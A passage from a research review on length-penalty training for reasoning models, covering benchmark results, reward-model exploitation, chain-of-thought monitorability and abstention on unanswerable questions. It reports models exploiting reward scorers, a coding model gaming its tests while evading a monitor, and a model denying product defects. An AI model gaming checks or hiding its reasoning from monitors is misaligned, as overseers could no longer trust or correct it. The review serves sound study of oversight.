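| LC-R1 | 79.0 | 546 | 36.0 | 7,972 | 32.0 | 6,971 |
| AdaptThink | 83.6 | 716 | 44.7 | 5,806 | 30.7 | 6,883 |
| ThinkPrune | 81.8 | 609 | 46.0 | 6,236 | 36.0 | 5,582 |
| DeepScaleR | 85.4 | 1,358 | 58.0 | 8,473 | 39.3 | 8,074 |
| When2Think | 85.7 | 1,052 | 56.0 | 10,236 | 40.0 | 9,549 |

LC-R1 clearly lost accuracy on AIME 2024, by the equivalent of three problems, but the other methods mostly did not. ThinkPrune cut its tokens there by 56% with no change in pass@3, and AdaptThink's losses of 1.3 points are well within the variation between runs.

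When2Think gained 10 points on AIME 2024 while using 28% fewer tokens than the starting model. But DeepScaleR, which trained on the same problems and isn't an efficiency method, did about as well on both AIME exams with about 16% fewer tokens. Most of When2Think's gain on hard problems may therefore come from reinforcement learning on those problems, and little of it from the per-problem pressure. On the easy benchmark, where the pressure should be greatest, When2Think's outputs grew by 78%, although accuracy also rose.

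Hard problems don't always need long reasoning, so such rules can also put almost no pressure on a model to shorten its longest, least productive traces.

Developers can control output length by changing the training problems instead of the reward. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) argues that discarding easy problems, as *DAPO* does, makes outputs grow longer, and proposes keeping them in the training set as a length regulariser. Easy problems give the model examples of short, correct solutions, so this method needs no explicit penalty on tokens.

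### Learning to please the scorer

Tokens can be counted exactly, though a reward based on their number is easy to exploit. A reward model's estimate of verbosity or difficulty can be wrong, and reinforcement learning tends to produce outputs that exploit these errors because it reinforces whatever scores well.

Cai and colleagues' reward models are especially open to exploitation. Each is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate QwQ-32B's scores, which differ from human ratings by more than a point on average. Those scores were given to OmniThought traces from strong teacher models, whereas the model in training writes a different kind of text that keeps changing. It could raise a low RV score by restating each line, or get a high CD score by naming a theorem it never uses. Half of the RV score depends on token count, so padding can change the score even if a judge would recognize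 it as padding.

The verbosity and difficulty terms also apply to wrong answers. When every attempt in a group has the same result, these terms are usually the only source of differences in reward, and GRPO's normalization enlarges even small differences. A reward model's random error can then determine which attempts the update reinforces. The target interval gives some protection that a reward rising with the score does not, because all attempts inside the interval get the same reward.

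No direct evidence shows whether this happened in the OmniThought experiment. Accuracy rose, so any exploitation didn't prevent improvement, but a model can get better at mathematics while also exploiting the reward model. The closest example is Yu and colleagues' reward for causally important reasoning, which involved no judge and still led one model to write lists of unexplained numbers. Cai and colleagues themselves warn that the reward models may pass on the teachers' biases and errors.

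An inexpensive check would be to have QwQ-32B, a judge from another model family and a few human annotators rate traces from several points in training. If the reward models' scores moved towards the target while the other ratings did not change, the trained model would have learned to exploit the reward models' errors.

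## What training for shorter reasoning does to oversight and abstention

Shorter traces take less compute to generate, but a reward for brevity could remove passages that people and other models need to check how a model reached its answer and to catch unwanted behaviour. It could also affect whether a model detects that a question lacks the information needed to answer it.

### Why traces help with oversight

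*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and safety institutes, gives two reasons why reading traces can work. The first is necessity. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps while producing one token, so on a hard enough task it has to write intermediate results in the trace and read them back. The second is propensity, because models often reason in writing even when they don't need to. For example, models that exploit flaws in their tests have often first written that they would.

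Korbak and colleagues warn that a length penalty might lead a model to skip important reasoning steps. The risk is greatest where the model tends to write out its reasoning but doesn't need to. They say traces may remain useful on tasks the model can't do without written reasoning.

They ran no experiments on length penalties. Two later studies each tested only one kind of penalty, and their results differed. One found that penalising word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, while the other found that penalising traces above a fixed length reduced monitorability on toy tasks.

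### Predicting a model's other answers

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think with GRPO on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems. They applied length pressure to each model in three ways: ThinkPrune's hard cap, L1's length target stated in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other answers to the same problem. This produced nine trained models. They ran the three L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which gave 15 settings in total to compare with the original models.

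Their measure of faithfulness comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). If an explanation reflects what determines a model's answer, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. In six of the seven datasets, the model predicts something about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave. In the seventh, it chooses whom an autonomous vehicle should spare.

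For each question, the researchers pick a second one from the same dataset that differs in one or two features. Another model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer and guesses how the first model will answer the second question. It guesses once without the trace and once with it. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the predictor's accuracies without and with the trace, the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is

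$$\text{NSG}=\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

For the original Olmo model, the trace raised accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%. That is 13.7 points out of a possible 35.8, so NSG is 38%. An NSG of 100% means the trace makes every prediction correct, zero means it doesn't help, and a negative value means it makes predictions less accurate.

Explanations are imperfect guides even without length training. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found values from 11% to 37%. They mainly tested explanations written for users, but their conclusions also held for reasoning traces. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was avoiding active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

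The table gives NSG, in per cent, before and after length training in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiment.

| Length training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6 | 29.0 | 38.5 |
| Comparison within the group | 33.1 | 23.0 | 29.7 |
| L1, 512-token target | 30.6 | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| L1, 1,000-token target | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.3 |
| L1, 3,000-token target | 25.3 | 26.4 | 20.3 |

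Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but brevity alone can't explain the losses. The within-group comparison shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised NSG by 3.3 points. ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 42% and Olmo's by 29% without reducing NSG.

### When the answers stop following the trace

Most of the damage came from models giving less consistent answers. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured how often they matched the most common one. Across the 15 settings, the change in consistency correlated with the change in NSG at 0.87, compared with 0.46 for the change in trace length. Part of the stronger correlation is to be expected, because nobody can reliably predict an answer that varies between attempts.

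On the diabetes dataset, the Olmo model began with an NSG of 76.7% and almost perfect consistency, at 99.4%. L1 training with a 1,000-token target cut NSG to 11.8% and left consistency at 83.5%. The original model answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and it cited glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. After training, it answered yes in 91% of attempts for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably.

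NSG can fall even if each of those traces still accurately describes the attempt that produced its answer. Either way, a doctor who reads one trace to learn how the model treats similar patients is worse off.

To separate the two effects, the researchers calculated the highest NSG possible for an observer who always guesses the model's most common answer. In most settings where NSG dropped, the fall in this ceiling accounted for more than half of the drop. But for Qwen3-4B with the two smaller L1 targets, it accounted for only about a quarter, so the traces themselves had probably become less informative.

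The largest losses in faithfulness also came from models that the training had damaged in other ways. After L1 training, Olmo's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92% to between 67% and 71%. Its traces averaged 1,200 to 1,400 tokens whatever the target length, so it had barely learned to follow the length instruction. ThinkPrune and the comparison within the group kept all three models' accuracy at 90% to 93%. Faithfulness still fell in three of those six settings, by roughly 4 to 10 points. Faithfulness can therefore fall even when accuracy holds, but the L1 results exaggerate the risk from a length penalty that works properly.

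Traces were least helpful when the second question changed the model's answer, which is when an observer most needs to know what the model relies on. Here even the original models' traces lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. For example, the original Olmo model answered no for one patient and yes for another who differed only in having a medium instead of a low genetic risk. In its trace for the first patient, the model had set genetic risk aside and settled on glucose, which led all three predictors to expect another no. Length training lowered accuracy on such questions by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

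### Detecting outside influence

Monitorability is a narrower property, because an observer may only need to know whether a particular influence affected an answer, and one sentence in the reasoning trace can show that. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested two kinds of influence: information about a user's preferences, and a sentence in a medical question that favoured a wrong option. Another language model, acting as the monitor, read only the trace and judged whether the added information had influenced the answer.

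Their score, which runs from 0 to 1, rewards catching real influence without raising false alarms:

$$\text{TPR}\times\sqrt{\text{TNR}_0\,\text{TNR}_1}$$

TPR is the monitor's adjusted detection rate. $\text{TNR}_0$ is the share of traces it correctly clears when the researchers add nothing, and $\text{TNR}_1$ is the share it clears when they add the information but the model doesn't give the suggested answer. The detection rate needs adjusting because the model would sometimes have given the suggested answer anyway. If the added information raises the frequency of that answer from 30% to 60%, at least half of those answers are due to it. A monitor that flags 40% of all traces giving that answer after the information is added gets an adjusted rate of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If it also clears 90% of the traces in each of the other two groups, its score is 0.72.

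Length training did little harm when the influence was a user's preference, lowering scores by at most 0.08 even when traces were up to 70% shorter. On the medical questions, most models lost 0.1 or less, but all three models trained with L1's 512-token target lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Under such heavy compression, traces less often presented the added sentence as a reason for the answer.

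The loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's traces than on their final length. Olmo with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B after ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A minimum token count would therefore be a poor safeguard, and developers would do better to compare each model with its earlier version.

A model can also become easier to influence while its score stays steady. After training with the within-group comparison, Olmo was more easily swayed by a claim about what doctors usually diagnose. The claim raised the frequency of the suggested answer by 25 percentage points in the original model and by 39 points in the trained one. Susceptibility to users' preferences mostly stayed the same or fell.

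The experiment covers only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and their length training used only mathematics. The researchers trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and left the original weights frozen. Training all the weights on a wider range of tasks could change the traces more.

Predicting an outcome from a short description of a patient probably doesn't require long reasoning, so the results mostly concern models' habit of reasoning in writing and don't test Korbak and colleagues' stronger argument about tasks that require it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered a test in which agents carry out long tasks with hidden objectives, but even 32-billion-parameter models couldn't complete them reliably enough.

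### Training traces to be informative

Developers could also try to repair traces after shortening them. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a separate stage of training that rewards a trace for carrying information about the output that follows. For each prompt, the model writes n traces, each followed by an output. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives output i after trace k, and $T_i$ the number of tokens in output i. The reward for trace i and its output is

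$$r_i=\frac{1}{T_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1}+\dots+p_{in})/n}$$

Suppose the output is the single token "yes", with probability 0.9 after its own trace and 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 after the three others. The average over all four traces is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the probability were 0.9 after every trace, the reward would be zero, because reading this particular trace would not help predict the output.

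The method caps the highest rewards within each group, so the update concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalises changes in what the model outputs after a given trace, which discourages the model from giving familiar words new, private meanings. It uses no judge and no labels of good or bad behaviour, so the model gets no feedback from a monitor that it could learn to exploit.

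To test the method on shortened reasoning, Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty for 200 steps. A model judge gave each trace two ratings from 0 to 4, one for whether it contained the reasoning needed to reach the output and one for whether a person could follow it. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings. In the table, the score after repair is calculated from the reported recovery of 56% of the loss, and the trace lengths come from a separate test on GPQA questions.

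| Model | Monitorability, GPQA-Diamond | Median tokens, GPQA | Accuracy, GPQA-Diamond | Accuracy, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.79 | 681 | 50.4 | 77.9 |
| 100 steps of shortening | 3.62 | 315 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| 200 steps of shortening | 3.48 | 230 | 44.3 | 58.8 |
| 200 steps, then repair | about 3.66 | 311 | 46.6 | 64.2 |

Cutting traces by about two-thirds lowered monitorability by only 0.3 points on this scale. The 19-point drop in AIME accuracy was more serious, although Anwar and colleagues describe the effect on performance as slight.

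The repair worked, and two other judges also scored the repaired traces higher. But stopping the shortening halfway worked almost as well, giving traces of nearly the same length, the same GPQA accuracy and a score only about 0.04 lower. On AIME, the repair recovered 24% of the lost monitorability and gave up 27% of the token savings. The researchers acknowledge that simply rewarding longer traces was competitive in this experiment.

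In one example, a multiple-choice question about neural networks, the shortened and repaired models both chose the right option. The shortened model's trace included only the claim that many of the other statements were false, while the repaired model's longer trace included reasons for rejecting most of them. Someone checking the answer could verify those reasons one by one.

The method has stronger support from two models that earlier training had taught to misbehave and conceal it. The first, a coding model, gamed its tests in 86% of attempts, and a monitor caught 1% of those. After the new training, it gamed them in 27% of attempts, and the monitor caught 37% of those while falsely flagging about 4% of its other attempts. A control model rewarded only for longer traces wrote about as much, but the monitor caught 4% of its gamed attempts. The second, a customer-service model, denied product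 defects. After the new training, its denials fell from 56% to 25%, and the monitor's detection rate for the remaining ones rose from 40% to 93%.

Traces can become more informative without getting longer. When Anwar and colleagues applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and tested it on harmful requests, the model's average trace length fell from 482 tokens to 429. A monitor reading partial traces still became better at predicting whether the response would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 64% to 75%. It isn't yet known how well such gains survive further training or deliberate attempts to avoid detection.

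### Declining questions that lack information

Sometimes the right response is to say that the question can't be answered. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, using grade-school math problems missing one necessary number and a broader collection that includes questions with false premises and questions with no known answer.

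They first gave some of the questions to people. Each participant judged whether six questions were answerable, then typed an answer or explained what was missing. The analysis covered the 83 of 126 participants who passed an attention check. These participants recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, though less accurately than answerable ones, and their response times didn't clearly differ between the two.

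Reasoning models recognised unanswerable questions less accurately than people did, even with a prompt warning that information might be missing. They also tended to write longer traces for these questions, although the evidence for that difference was weaker. Models trained to reason at length did worse than instruction-tuned versions of the same models. They typically mentioned the missing information in the first quarter of the trace and then kept reasoning. In some failures, the model made up a plausible number and calculated with it.

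Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore designed a reward, SURE, that penalises reasoning after this first mention. If a trace has n sentences and a judge finds the first mention of missing information in sentence k, the reward is

$$r=0.5+0.5\,c-0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

where c is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Declining an unanswerable question counts as correct. If the mention comes in sentence 10 of 40 and the model then declines, the reward is 0.63. Stopping at sentence 12 would raise it to 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by delaying the mention, but the researchers found no sign of this. If the judge finds no mention in the first 1,000 tokens, the last term is zero.

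They compared SURE with a reward for correctness alone and with a reward for correctness plus an ordinary length penalty. The token counts in the table are averages over four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The percentages cover the three smaller models on the broader collection, excluding subjective questions and questions with false premises.

| Reward | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions right |
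|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 | 1,055 | 69 | 72 |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | 1,068 | 85 | 69 |
| Correctness and length penalty | 243 | 275 | 84 | 64 |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | 77 | 72 |

The paper's title overstates the role of efficiency. All three rewards made models more willing to decline, and SURE did so least on these questions. This is probably because all three rewarded declining when appropriate, and about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. The paper also gives two different figures for the average gain, 14.7% in the abstract and 0.175 (17.5 points) in the results.

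Training with SURE roughly halved the tokens models used on unanswerable questions without reducing their accuracy on answerable ones. The ordinary length penalty saved more tokens but lowered accuracy by 8 points. It also left the models less flexible. When a prompt stressed that an unanswerable question was important, the smaller models trained with the length penalty added about 100 tokens of reasoning, compared with about 350 for those trained with SURE.

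These runs don't show how the usual length training affects abstention, because that training uses only problems with known answers and never rewards a model for declining. A model trained with a length penalty on answerable questions alone, then tested on unanswerable ones, would provide the missing comparison.
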